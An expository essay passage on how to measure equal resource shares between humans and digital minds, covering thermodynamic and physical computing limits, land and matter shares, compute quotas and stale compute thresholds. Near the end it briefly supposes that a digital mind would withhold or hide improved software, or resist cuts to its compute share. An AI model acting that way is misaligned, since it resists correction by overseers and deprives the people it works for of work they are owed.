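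*Aggregate Energy, Efficiency and Productivity Measurement* (Berndt, 1978) illustrates the difference between energy and free energy with a home oil furnace. The furnace delivers about 60 percent of the fuel's heat to the rooms, but warming those rooms requires only 8 percent of the work the fuel could have done. By the second measure, a heat pump that runs on an engine and recovers its waste heat reaches 20 percent.

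Free energy is a better measure of a share than total energy. Measuring total energy would treat a charged battery and a tank of lukewarm water as equal if they held the same number of joules. It would also exaggerate the conflict between humans and digital minds, since a mind that draws one kilowatt gives off one kilowatt of heat, which a person could use to warm a flat.

*Negentropy*, a closely related quantity, is how far a system is from maximum disorder, and physicists can count it in bits. A memory of a billion zeros has a billion bits of negentropy, while a memory of a billion random bits has none. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found in 1961 how much free energy it takes to reset a random memory to all zeros.

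Imagine a box with one gas molecule inside and a partition down the middle. The box stores a bit, which is 0 if the molecule is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 without looking at what it was. To do this, pull out the partition, so that the molecule can move through the whole volume V, and then slowly push in a piston from the right until only the left half remains. The molecule presses on the piston with a pressure of kT divided by the volume, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up the work as the volume shrinks from V to V/2 gives

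W = kT ln V − kT ln(V/2) = kT ln 2

The molecule is no hotter at the end than at the start, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. At 300 K, this heat is 1.38×10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules.

Erasing one bit of memory at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, however well the machine is designed. The memory has two equally likely states before the erasure and one afterwards, so its entropy, or disorder, falls by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics forbids a fall in total entropy, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2, which takes at least kT ln 2 of heat. Antoine Bérut and colleagues approached this limit in a 2012 experiment, using a microscopic glass bead that a laser held in one of two positions.

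Current chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires. At Sharma's rate of 10¹² operations per joule, one operation takes as much energy as erasing 350 million bits would at the limit. Each operation does erase many bits of intermediate results. If it erases a thousand, a chip's efficiency could still improve about 350,000-fold, and the example digital mind would then run on three milliwatts.

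Thinking could in principle use even less than three milliwatts, because Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information but not for calculating. An ordinary AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, loses information because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. A *reversible* computer uses gates that keep enough information to run backwards. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that such a machine can do any calculation by recording every step, copying out the answer and then running in reverse to clear the record. Its energy use per operation can in principle fall below kT ln 2, although storing answers takes blank memory and correcting errors still requires erasing bits.

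Reversible computing needs more memory and runs more slowly. Berndt describes the same kind of tradeoff in heating. Better equipment saves fuel, but a household would have to spend practically without limit to reach the theoretical minimum, so it makes sense to waste some. If we counted only joules, a slow reversible computer with a huge memory would seem to use almost nothing, even if it tied up hardware that a thousand other minds wanted.

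An allowance of free energy therefore does not correspond to a fixed amount of thought. The amount also depends on temperature. Halving the temperature halves the energy needed to erase a bit, so a mind that waits for colder surroundings can erase more bits with the same store. On Earth today, counting in bits of negentropy instead of joules of free energy would change very little, because humans and data centres release their heat into air at roughly the same temperature.

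Free energy also leaves out most of what distinguishes one source from another. Berndt points out that the price per Btu differs between coal, gas and electricity because buyers also care about weight, cleanliness, safety and ease of storage. A more basic difference for humans is that they can eat wheat but not electricity, though almost all the energy in both is free energy. At the prices assumed earlier, wheat is also cheaper, at about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour compared with 9 for electricity.

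### What to count as a mind's energy use

Measuring shares in joules requires deciding which joules belong to whom. The human body's 120 watts don't include the energy used by the tractors, fertiliser factories, lorries and ovens that supply its food. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated in 2011 that the food system uses about 30 percent of the world's end-use energy, which works out at more than 400 watts per person. People also use energy for heating, transport and industry.

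A digital mind's energy use also depends on whether we count the electricity it draws or the fuel burned to generate it. If a power station turns 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity, a mind that draws 1.2 to 1.5 kilowatts needs 3 to 3.8 kilowatts of fuel. Wind turbines burn no fuel, so the same mind's total is smaller when wind supplies its electricity. Berndt notes that analysts who counted the fuel could get a figure up to five times that of analysts who counted the electricity.

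Humans and digital minds differ most in how much sunlight they need. Averaged over day and night, the ground receives around 180 watts per square metre, so the farmland that feeds an average person receives about a megawatt. Crops turn only a tiny part of it into food. A digital mind running on 20 percent efficient solar panels would need only 6 to 7.5 kilowatts of sunlight.

| What counts | One human | One digital mind (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | Digital mind's use relative to a human's |
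|---|---|---|---|
| Brain or chips only | 20 W | 1 kW | 50 times |
| Whole body, or chips with overheads | 120 W | 1.2 to 1.5 kW | 10 to 13 times |
| The same plus the fuel behind food | about 550 W | 1.2 to 1.5 kW | 2 to 3 times |
| All energy, world average, with electricity from fuel | 2.3 kW | 3 to 3.8 kW | 1.3 to 1.6 times |
| The same for an American | 8.6 kW | 3 to 3.8 kW | about 0.4 times |
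| Sunlight on farmland or solar panels | about 1 MW | 6 to 7.5 kW | about 1/150 |

The ratio changes by a factor of several thousand from the first row to the last, although both minds stay the same. Someone could therefore portray digital minds as excessive consumers by choosing the first row, or humans by choosing the last.

It is clearly unfair, for example, to compare a human's food with a digital mind's fuel, or a chip's electricity with an American's whole way of life. A reasonable rule would count whatever energy others could use if a mind didn't. For a human's food, that would include the tractor's diesel and some of the sunlight on the field, because someone could put solar panels there. How much of the sunlight counts would depend on what else the land is good for, since sunlight on a dry mountain pasture far from any power line is worth very little to anyone else.

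The totals also overlap. The world average of 2.3 kilowatts per person already includes the data centres. If digital minds did paid work for people, the same electricity would be counted in both populations' totals. RenewEconomy's *Can we power both humanity and machines with cheap renewables?*, a commentary by Brydon Wang and Gabriel Wong, proposes separate allocations called "Energy for Humans" and "Energy for Robots". Hospitals belong to the first and data centres to the second, but a data centre that analyses a hospital's scans belongs to both. A rough division may be good enough to protect households from being outbid, which is the proposal's aim, but it wouldn't be good enough to measure whether two populations had equal shares.

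### Altman's comparison

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew a boundary of this kind in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. Asked about AI's use of electricity, he replied, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human." *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he mentioned twenty years of food and then the roughly 100 billion people whose lives and learning made today's humans possible. He thought it was fair to compare the energy a trained model uses to answer a question with the energy a human uses to answer it, and that AI had "probably" caught up.

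*Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticised the comparison. Gizmodo granted that people and civilisation have used a lot of energy, but noted that Altman's remark got a colder reception online than at the event.

The comparison again depends on which energy is counted. At 120 watts, a person's food comes to 21 megawatt-hours over twenty years. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from 2024, took 30.84 million H100-hours. At 700 watts per chip, that is about 21,600 megawatt-hours, which equals the food energy of roughly a thousand people from birth to age twenty. If all the energy a person uses is counted, it equals the twenty-year use of 54 people at the world average, or 14 at the American average.

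Adding human evolution doesn't help Altman's case much, because language models learn from what those 100 billion people wrote and discovered. If the energy those people used counts towards producing a person, it also counts towards producing the model.

Altman's case is stronger for single questions. In June 2025 he put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, about what a human brain uses in one minute or a whole body in ten seconds. By this figure, the model uses far less energy than a person who takes half an hour to answer the same question. Quiroz-Gutierrez cautions that the number predates GPT-5 and that some queries use much more. Also, a person who gives a question to ChatGPT still eats, so the query adds 0.34 watt-hours to the world's energy use without saving any.

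Altman was comparing two ways of getting answers, and for that purpose it makes some sense to treat a childhood as overhead. It makes much less sense when deciding shares, because a childhood is part of the life the share is meant to support. If a model were a mind with interests, its training might also be part of its life, or it might be only the process that created it. The distinction would make little practical difference for a mind with many copies. Llama's training energy, divided among a million copies, comes to 22 kilowatt-hours each, less than the example digital mind uses in a day.

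### One human for a month or ten digital minds for a year

Shulman and Bostrom present their 120-to-one example as a hypothetical. They write that if it were true, it would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when energy is scarce. How far away that ratio is depends on the boundary. The table below assumes that the example mind draws one kilowatt today and that efficiency keeps improving by 40 percent a year.

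| What sustains the human | Energy left for each digital mind | Improvement needed | Years at 40 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, 120 W | 1 W | 1,000-fold | 21 |
| Food and the fuel behind it, 550 W | 4.6 W | 220-fold | 16 |
| World average, 2.3 kW | 19 W | 52-fold | 12 |
| American average, 8.6 kW | 72 W | 14-fold | 8 |
| Sunlight on farmland, 1 MW | about 8 kW of sunlight | none | 0 |

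Landauer's principle rules out none of these. Even at the 10¹⁵ operations per joule required in the most demanding row, each operation could erase a few hundred thousand bits. So the condition could well be met, and if sunlight on fields counts, it already has been for a mind of this size.

Its implications are less clear. If the shortage is temporary, giving the energy to the human saves a life and only delays the digital minds, since they can pause. If it is permanent, ten minds lose a year of experience for every month the human lives, and the argument for favoring them is much stronger. That argument also assumes that a year means as much to each of the ten as it does to a human, which we cannot check with any meter.

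Energy may not stay scarce. In a podcast conversation, Wiblin and Shulman consider an economy that harvests 5 or 10 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth. That would supply about a million watts per person, enough to run 50,000 brain-sized digital minds for every human alive if they were as efficient as the brain, which uses 20 watts. A person could live as people do now on 2.3 kilowatts, less than a quarter of one percent of that supply per person.

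Measuring such a division only in kilowatts hides a possible harm to humans. Supplying a million watts per person would require covering an area equal to about three quarters of the world's land with solar panels, even if they were 40 percent efficient, twice as efficient as ordinary ones. Unless most of the panels were at sea or in space, people could receive their full share of the energy and have nowhere to grow food.

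## Matter and space as the measure, and the physical limits of computation

A guaranteed area of land would prevent that outcome directly. Someone who holds half a hectare of good farmland can feed themselves regardless of the price of compute or how much electricity everyone else uses.

Matter and space have other advantages as a measure. Copying a digital mind doesn't create new land or atoms, so the total to be shared stays fixed. Surveyors can measure land and scales can measure matter. A kilogram will mean the same thing in a century, whereas FLOP/s already depend on how many bits a chip uses per number. People also have long experience dividing space. Land registries record who holds which plot, and states have divided up nearly all the planet's land, much of its sea and the air above both.

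Matter and land vary in quality, which is the obvious weakness of using them as a measure. A kilogram of copper is worth more than a kilogram of sand to almost anyone, and a hectare of the Sahara won't feed a family. A workable rule would have to grade soils and materials, and those grades are weights, so the measure would again be an index, though it might still be a fairly simple one.

A harder problem is that a digital mind may need so little matter that an equal share barely limits it. This depends partly on how much computation a kilogram of matter can do and whether there is a maximum amount of matter a digital mind can use.

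### What one kilogram could compute

To flip a bit from 0 to 1, a physical system has to move to a new state that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the old one. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that this takes a minimum time, which depends on the system's average energy E above its lowest possible level:

Δt ≥ πħ/2E

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05×10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The system can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) applied this limit to a one-kilogram computer that could use all of its mass as energy. E = mc² gives 9×10¹⁶ joules, so the limit is about 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations per second.

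These operations are single logical steps, such as flipping a bit. Even if one floating-point operation takes a thousand of them, the kilogram could run 5×10³² example digital minds if speed were the only limit. In a later paper, *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd explains that if N logic gates share the energy, each works N times more slowly, so the total number of operations per second stays the same.

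Hans-Joachim Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. He combined E = mc² with the uncertainty principle to get c²/h, or 1.36×10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram, where h is 2πħ. *Molecular Electronics* writes Lloyd's limit as 4mc²/h, which is four times Bremermann's, a difference that hardly matters for dividing resources. Lloyd reports that critics faulted Bremermann for misreading the uncertainty principle, among other things, so the Margolus-Levitin theorem is the better foundation.

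The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on memory. A sphere of mass m and radius R can store at most

I = 2πcmR / (ħ ln 2)

bits, or about 2.58×10⁴³ × m × R in kilograms and metres. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, that is 1.6×10⁴² bits. Lloyd's own estimate for the same litre is far lower, about 2×10³¹ bits, because he counts the states that radiation with that much energy could take. At a petabyte each, this is still enough for 2.7×10¹⁵ example minds.

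Bekenstein's limit increases with the radius, so squeezing a kilogram into a smaller space reduces how much information it can store. At the extreme, the kilogram becomes a black hole and can hold only 3.8×10¹⁶ bits. That is less than five petabytes, about the same as the fast memory of the supercomputer El Capitan. Lloyd calculates that the black hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

| One kilogram of | Operations per second | Bits stored |
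|---|---|---|
| Matter at Lloyd's limits, in one litre | 5×10⁵⁰ | 2×10³¹ |
| Black hole | 5×10⁵⁰ | 4×10¹⁶ |
| Ordinary matter, one bit per atom | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁵ |
| NVIDIA B200 board | 6×10¹⁴ (FLOP/s) | 3.5×10¹¹ |
| Human brain | 7×10¹⁴ (FLOP/s) | 6×10¹⁵ |

The figures for the board come from NVIDIA, which lists a weight of 32 kilograms for eight B200 chips and their connections. The table uses half the advertised speed because the advertised figure relies on a shortcut that skips zeros. The figures for the brain assume 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a petabyte of memory in 1.4 kilograms, though Carlsmith's range for the speed runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. On these numbers, a kilogram of board calculates about as fast as a kilogram of brain but has about 16,000 times less memory.

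The board is some 36 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's limit, or 33 if each floating-point operation counts as a thousand logical ones. Engineers are unlikely to close that gap, because Lloyd's computer would have to turn all its matter into energy, and at a billion degrees its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Someone who received this one-kilogram computer as an "equal share of matter" could need a power throughput of 4×10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun, just to remove its errors.

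Lloyd's more modest case, which stores one bit per atom and performs 10⁴⁰ operations a second, is still extreme. If each operation erased a bit at room temperature, Landauer's principle would require at least 3×10¹⁹ watts, over a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The memory is more realistic, since experimenters have already stored bits on single atoms.

Most of a kilogram's energy is stored in its mass and isn't used for computing. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) notes that quantum computers reach the Margolus-Levitin limit if one counts only the energy that drives their logic gates. The limit therefore depends on energy, and mass enters only through E = mc².

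Space also limits computation. Hsu (2006) points out in *Physical limits on information processing* that faster computation takes more energy, and that too much energy in one place collapses into a black hole. The most energy a sphere can hold without collapsing is proportional to its radius, so the maximum number of operations per second also grows only with the radius. Eight times the volume therefore only doubles this maximum. The limit is too high to be a practical ceiling for a division by volume, because a machine one metre in radius would reach it only if it had more than a hundred times the mass of the Earth.

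### Heat and signal delay

Two more ordinary limits matter much sooner. A computer produces heat throughout its volume but can lose it only through its surface. Suppose a sphere of radius R produces P watts per cubic metre and cools by radiating into empty space at temperature T. It produces P × (4/3)πR³ watts and radiates σT⁴ × 4πR², where σ is 5.67×10⁻⁸. Setting these equal gives the largest possible radius:

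R = 3σT⁴/P

This formula comes from Anders Sandberg's blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, whose title refers to an imagined computer the size of a planet. If the sphere produced as much heat per litre as a human brain and could run at 3,600 kelvins, the temperature at which molecular materials melt, its radius could be two kilometres. At body temperature, its radius could be 11 centimetres.

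Real machines get around this by pumping the heat out. In a 135-kilowatt AI rack from Lenovo, liquid carries away about 90 percent of the heat. Facilities Dive reports that NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin rack removes all of its heat with liquid, using water at 45 °C. The version sold by the hardware maker Gigabyte takes up 1.66 cubic metres, and its 72 chips can draw 166 kilowatts. If a solid ball of such hardware had to cool by radiation alone at 45 °C, its radius could be at most 1.7 centimetres.

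However, coolant pipes take up room. In Sandberg's model, the volume left for processors in a large sphere grows with R² instead of R³, so doubling the radius takes eight times the space but provides only four times the computation. With his figures for one proposed type of chip, processors could fill only half a percent of a sphere one kilometre in radius. (His post gives about a tenth of a percent, apparently because he multiplied by a ratio that his formula divides by.) If the chips were reversible and ran at 3 percent of full speed, each would produce a thousandth of the heat, and processors could fill 86 percent of the sphere. The sphere would then do over five times as much computing in total.

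Bradbury had made a related objection to planet-sized computers in a mailing-list post, *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999). He argued that a solid machine as big as Jupiter would spend most of its energy pumping coolant and couldn't use all of a star's power without melting. The alternative in his title, the Matrioshka brain, is usually imagined as nested shells of computers around a star.

The other limit is the speed of light. A signal needs at least 2R/c seconds to cross a sphere of radius R. *Matrioshka Brains*, a set of astronomy course notes based on Sandberg's work, gives a measure of whether the parts of a system can keep up with one another:

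S = size / (time per step × signal speed)

The human brain is about 10 centimetres across and its signals travel at about 100 metres a second, so a signal crosses it in about a millisecond. Each of its steps also takes about a millisecond, so S, the ratio of crossing time to step time, is about 1. A chip has a lower S and behaves as a single unit. In a system with a high S, each part takes many steps before a signal reaches it from the far side.

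A digital mind with signals at light speed could have the same S as a brain and be much larger, depending on how fast it thinks:

| Speed relative to a human | Time per step | Largest size at S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 millisecond | 300 km |
| 1,000 | 1 microsecond | 300 m |
| 1,000,000 | 1 nanosecond | 30 cm |

Doubling a mind's speed therefore doubles the operations per second it needs and cuts the volume it can occupy to an eighth. The hardware has to perform sixteen times as many operations per second in each litre, which makes the heat problem worse. At a million times human speed, the example mind would have to fit into about 14 litres, and running it at normal speed currently takes about 10 litres of a Vera Rubin rack.

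A mind can still use matter beyond this size for storage or for work that doesn't need quick answers from the centre, but it has to wait for the results and needs cables to fetch them. *The physics of information processing superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) describes a design for a planet-sized computer called Zeus. Only one percent of its connections are long-range, but they fill more than 99.9 percent of the volume. All the processors and memory fit into a layer 1.35 kilometres thick at the surface.

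A single fast mind gains less from each added kilogram of matter, and eventually very little. How much matter it can use before then depends on its design, and a mind that thinks slowly could use far more than a fast one.

### One mind or many

None of this limits how much matter a *population* of digital minds could use. If a fast mind can make good use of at most a thousand tonnes, a thousand such minds can use a million tonnes. Separate minds don't have to synchronize their thinking, so signal delays between them matter no more than the delay on a phone call. They also lose heat more easily when spaced apart, because dividing matter into smaller pieces increases its total surface area. A thousand one-kilogram spheres have ten times the surface area of one 1,000-kilogram sphere of the same material.

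Diminishing returns can even strengthen a population's case for more minds. Suppose the benefit a mind gets from m kilograms is √m. One mind with a million kilograms gets 1,000 units of benefit, while a million minds with one kilogram each get a million units. In general, N minds that share M kilograms equally get

N × √(M/N) = √(NM)

If each mind is limited to a fixed mass, the number of minds N grows in proportion to the total mass M, and so does their total benefit. The last tonne benefits the population as much as the first, even though the first few kilograms were enough for any one mind. The same is true for any benefit that levels off, not only for the square root used here as an example.

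Digital minds could therefore want much of the world's matter even though giant brains are impractical, because there could be many of them. The limits on brain size would keep their demand small if there were a few large digital minds and their number stayed fixed. Whether more minds should have a larger claim is a moral question that facts about heat and signal delay don't help answer.

A cap on mass per mind also depends on how one counts minds. Sandberg describes how a very large system could consist of units that are closely synchronised internally but exchange messages with each other more slowly, like computers on the web. In reply to a reader's comment, he says a Jupiter brain could be "a single gigantic intellect" or "a society of minds". If the limit were a thousand tonnes per mind, a million-tonne machine would be far over the limit if it counted as one mind, but exactly at the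 limit if it counted as a thousand minds.

Energy and heat are likely to limit a population of digital minds before matter does. The Earth absorbs about 1.2×10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. If digital minds on the ground ran on fusion and released one percent as much heat, the planet would warm by roughly 0.6 °C, before counting effects like melting ice. That much power could run a trillion example minds at today's efficiency. Their racks, at about 11 kilograms per mind, would weigh 11 billion tonnes, equal to a few years of the world's cement and steel production. Minds powered by sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway would add much less heat, and minds in space would add none.

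### What an equal share would mean

The figure of 11 kilograms per mind comes from an older rack, which TechRadar reports weighs 1.36 tonnes and draws 120 kilowatts, enough for 120 example minds. The figure excludes the power plant and is based only on computing speed, not memory. If each mind needed its petabyte in fast memory, it would take up more than 70 such racks, weighing about 100 tonnes.

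An adult weighs perhaps 65 kilograms, but the field that feeds them weighs much more. At average yields, growing enough wheat to feed an adult for a year, about 270 kilograms, takes about 750 square metres. The top 30 centimetres of soil on that plot weigh around 300 tonnes, and the crop also needs several hundred tonnes of water a year. Humans' need for this matter is hard to reduce, because plant roots need soil or something else to carry water and nutrients. Greenhouses that grow plants in water need less matter, but they usually need more energy and equipment.

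If everyone received 300 tonnes of matter, a human could just about live on wheat. A digital mind could use its share for racks that would run it and about 27,000 others, or possibly run it much faster. These racks would draw 27 megawatts, as much as the average energy supply of nearly 12,000 people, and equal shares of matter would not limit this power use. If everyone received 11 kilograms instead, the digital mind could keep running by this count, but the human's share would be less than the mass of an adult body and about that of a one-year-old child.

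The need for fast memory makes the comparison much closer today, since 100 tonnes is a third of the human's share. But memory could shrink a great deal. At one bit per atom, a petabyte would weigh less than a microgram. A speck of that size running a mind at the Landauer limit, which was estimated earlier to take three milliwatts, would give off less heat per square centimetre than a current processor. Engineers may never get near this, but no known law of physics rules it out. At that density, a share of 300 tonnes could hold nearly 400 trillion digital minds, which together would use about 6 percent of humanity's present energy supply.

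Area works somewhat better, because a digital mind's power supply takes up more room than its chips. In a Vera Rubin rack, the example mind occupies about as much floor as a credit card. To run on solar power, it needs 33 to 42 square metres of sunlit ground, while the human needs 750 for wheat alone. An equal share of the world's land would give each human about 1.8 hectares. A digital mind with that much land could cover it in panels and run about 450 minds like itself, or far more as chips improved.

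Volume is a less useful measure than either. A cubic metre under a mountain or in orbit could suit a digital mind, but a human needs space at the surface, with air, water and soil. Dividing space equally by volume could therefore leave humans with nowhere to live.

A minimum area of farmland per person would therefore protect human life better than a guaranteed sum of money or number of kilowatts, as long as the land had water and a tolerable climate. But land area would be a very poor measure of how much a digital mind had received, because two digital minds with identical plots could differ a thousandfold in how much they could think.

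## Compute quotas: fixed amounts, proportional shares and shares adjusted for efficiency

A digital mind runs on computation, so a grant of compute would measure more directly what it has received. But "a share of compute" can mean a fixed amount, a proportional share or a share adjusted for efficiency.

A *fixed quota* is a constant amount, such as the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that run the example mind at normal speed. A *proportional share* is 1/N of all existing compute, where N is the number of claimants, so it grows when people build data centres and shrinks when more claimants arrive. A *capability-indexed share* is enough compute for a stated capability, such as thinking as well and as fast as a human. Like a pension tied to the cost of living, the amount of hardware changes so that what it provides stays the same.

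Suppose a world has 10²² FLOP/s of compute and ten million claimants. A proportional share gives each claimant 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A fixed quota set at that amount gives the same result, as does a capability-indexed share if human-like thought takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The three rules would then be indistinguishable on the day the claimants sign the agreement.

### Universal basic compute

On the All-In podcast in 2024, Sam Altman wondered whether universal basic compute might one day replace universal basic income. TechSpot quotes him imagining that "everybody gets a slice of GPT-7's compute", which they could use, resell or donate, for example to cancer research. He didn't say how large a slice would be, but the natural reading is a proportional share, for humans only, that would grow with the total.

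If Bandi's estimate of the yearly value of AI compute is right, dividing that value equally among eight billion people would give each person $54 to $160 a year, or 20 to 60 hours on an H100. The lower figure would just about buy a year's supply of wheat. A share of one company's model would be worth less.

Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, objects that people can't pay rent with compute. People could resell Altman's slice, but this would expose them to the price of compute, which fell by half or more between late 2023 and late 2025. Weeks's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a compute allowance would run through infrastructure that the AI companies own, whereas voters can replace a legislature that sets a cash payment.

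Weeks quotes Altman in 2026 as believing less in universal basic income than he once did, and as proposing "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". An OpenAI policy paper from April 2026 suggests a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth.

It matters whether people own compute or only use it. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an analysis from the research institute Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank proposals by how much control they give people over the capital that produces most income. Cash payments give the least, since people control the capital only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate its owners. A sovereign wealth fund adds the state's rights as a shareholder, and handing out shares in companies lets citizens vote as shareholders and collect dividends themselves. Citizens would have the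 most control if they owned the machines themselves and had a switch to shut them down, because they could then withdraw capital as workers withdraw labour in a strike.

On this scale, hours on OpenAI's servers would give people little more control than cash, whereas owning the chips could give them much more. Trammell and Ho don't assume that more control is better. They point out that rich countries already support elderly and disabled people whose labour earns little, so payments might continue even if nobody needed human workers. They add that people who wanted capital could buy it with cash. They see three main reasons to hand out capital anyway: people may save too little or invest badly, concentrated ownership may threaten everyone else, and the state may be able to manage capital more cheaply than millions of small owners.

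These are reasons for giving compute to humans, who can live without it. A digital mind needs compute to run, so the grant is more like food to it than like shares in a company.

### How efficiency gains pull the rules apart

Algorithms improve over time, as chips do. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many AI tests into a single scale to compare models that had no tests in common. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level on this scale falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 216 (6 × 6 × 6) over three years.

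Suppose a digital mind's software improves at this rate. Suppose also that the world's compute doubles every year and the number of claimants stays the same. Someone who starts with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s then has the following after three years:

| Rule | Hardware after three years | What it can do, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 216 times as much |
| Proportional share | 8×10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1,728 times as much |
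| Capability-indexed share | 4.6×10¹² FLOP/s | the same |

Even a shrinking proportional share could do more each year. If the world's compute doubled and the number of claimants tripled every year, after three years each claimant would have 30 percent as much hardware as at the start, and that hardware would do 64 times as much.

A fixed ration of food doesn't become comparably more useful, because no new technique lets one person's food keep 216 people alive. If humans and digital minds agreed on fixed amounts of food and compute, the humans would still have enough to eat, while the digital minds could do 216 times as much with their compute as they could at the start.

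The amount of work a fixed quota allows grows even faster if the quota is set in watts instead of FLOP/s. At the 40 percent yearly improvement in operations per joule that Shiller gives, chips become 2.7 times as efficient in three years. Together with better algorithms, that lets a kilowatt do almost 600 times as much. A share indexed to keep capability constant would fall from one kilowatt to 1.7 watts over the same period. At Shiller's rate, the hardware gains could continue for nearly four decades before using up the 350,000-fold improvement that the thermodynamic limit might leave.

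A particular digital mind would not necessarily become six times more efficient every year. Ho and colleagues measured how much compute developers need to train a model to a given level, not how much it takes to run one. Developers can also start again with a better design, but an existing mind might not remain the same mind if it were redesigned. A detailed copy of a human brain would gain little from better methods of training language models.

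The rate also depends on the task. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that in image recognition, the efficiency of training a network to the level of AlexNet, an influential early network, doubled every 16 months. At that rate, efficiency grows by a factor of 4.8 in three years, not 216. The paper leaves open how far its trend applies to other tasks. An official who chose the wrong trend could misjudge the hardware needed by a factor of 45.

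Capability-indexed shares also raise the question of who should benefit from progress. When such a share falls to 1/216, it frees 99.5 percent of the hardware for someone else. If that hardware goes to humans, they receive all the benefit of the better software. If it goes to new digital minds, 216 can live as well as one did before. A digital mind that wrote the better software might reasonably feel cheated, and it would have a good reason not to write more or to keep it secret.

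Indexing shares to the efficiency of the best available software, instead of each mind's own, would restore that incentive, because a mind could keep whatever it gained by beating the standard. But minds that couldn't adopt the new methods, the detailed brain copy first among them, would lose hardware they still needed.

### Legal thresholds that went stale

Governments have written fixed amounts of compute into law, though for security rather than fairness. In 1994, the United States defined a supercomputer for export purposes as a machine capable of 1,500 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon caught up, and in 1999 Apple advertised a desktop Mac as powerful enough for the government to class it as a weapon. By 2002, the government had raised the threshold for many countries to 190,000 million, a 127-fold increase in eight years. In 2006, it also replaced the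 unit of measurement.

Those limits became too strict because hardware improved. A limit on the compute used to train an AI model becomes too loose, because better algorithms let developers build more capable models without reaching the limit. In October 2023, an executive order from President Biden required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order, but California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses the same number to define a frontier model. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a result that took 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 would take about 5×10²³ now.

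Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The best-known threshold in AI law, 10²⁶ operations, therefore misses most of a leading company's recent models. The law can still cover the company, because one model above the threshold is enough to make its developer a frontier developer.

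In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that the figure includes the later stages of training and calls it bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. He also thinks the effect depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, which seems right. If they still require more than 10²⁶, the threshold covers them for now, but the margin shrinks every year.

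A quota for digital minds would become outdated in the same way as the training threshold. An amount that seemed modest when it was agreed would let them do more and more, without anyone breaking the agreement. Legislators could revise the number, as the US government did with its export limits. But a digital mind would resist a cut much harder than an exporter resists a limit, because the mind may lose part of its life, while an exporter waiting for a revision loses some sales.

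### Capability limits and perplexity

The obvious remedy is to limit or guarantee capability itself. OpenAI proposed something like this in November 2026, for safety rather than fair shares. The proposal shows how hard it is to measure capability well enough to write it into a rule.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants AI developers to use *perplexity* as a shared metric. A language model reads a text and, before each token, gives a probability for every token that might come next. If the tokens that actually follow had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

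log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and perplexity is e raised to that number. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better. "Pretraining loss" is another name for log-perplexity when developers measure it after *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

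Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7. He proposes shared limits that developers would promise not to cross until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman extend this to a limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) says the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

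Perplexity does reflect gains in efficiency, which compute misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of the evaluator METR who prefers it to compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from greater efficiency. If developers learn to train an equally good model with a sixth of the compute, they can train a better one under the same compute limit, but not under the same perplexity limit.

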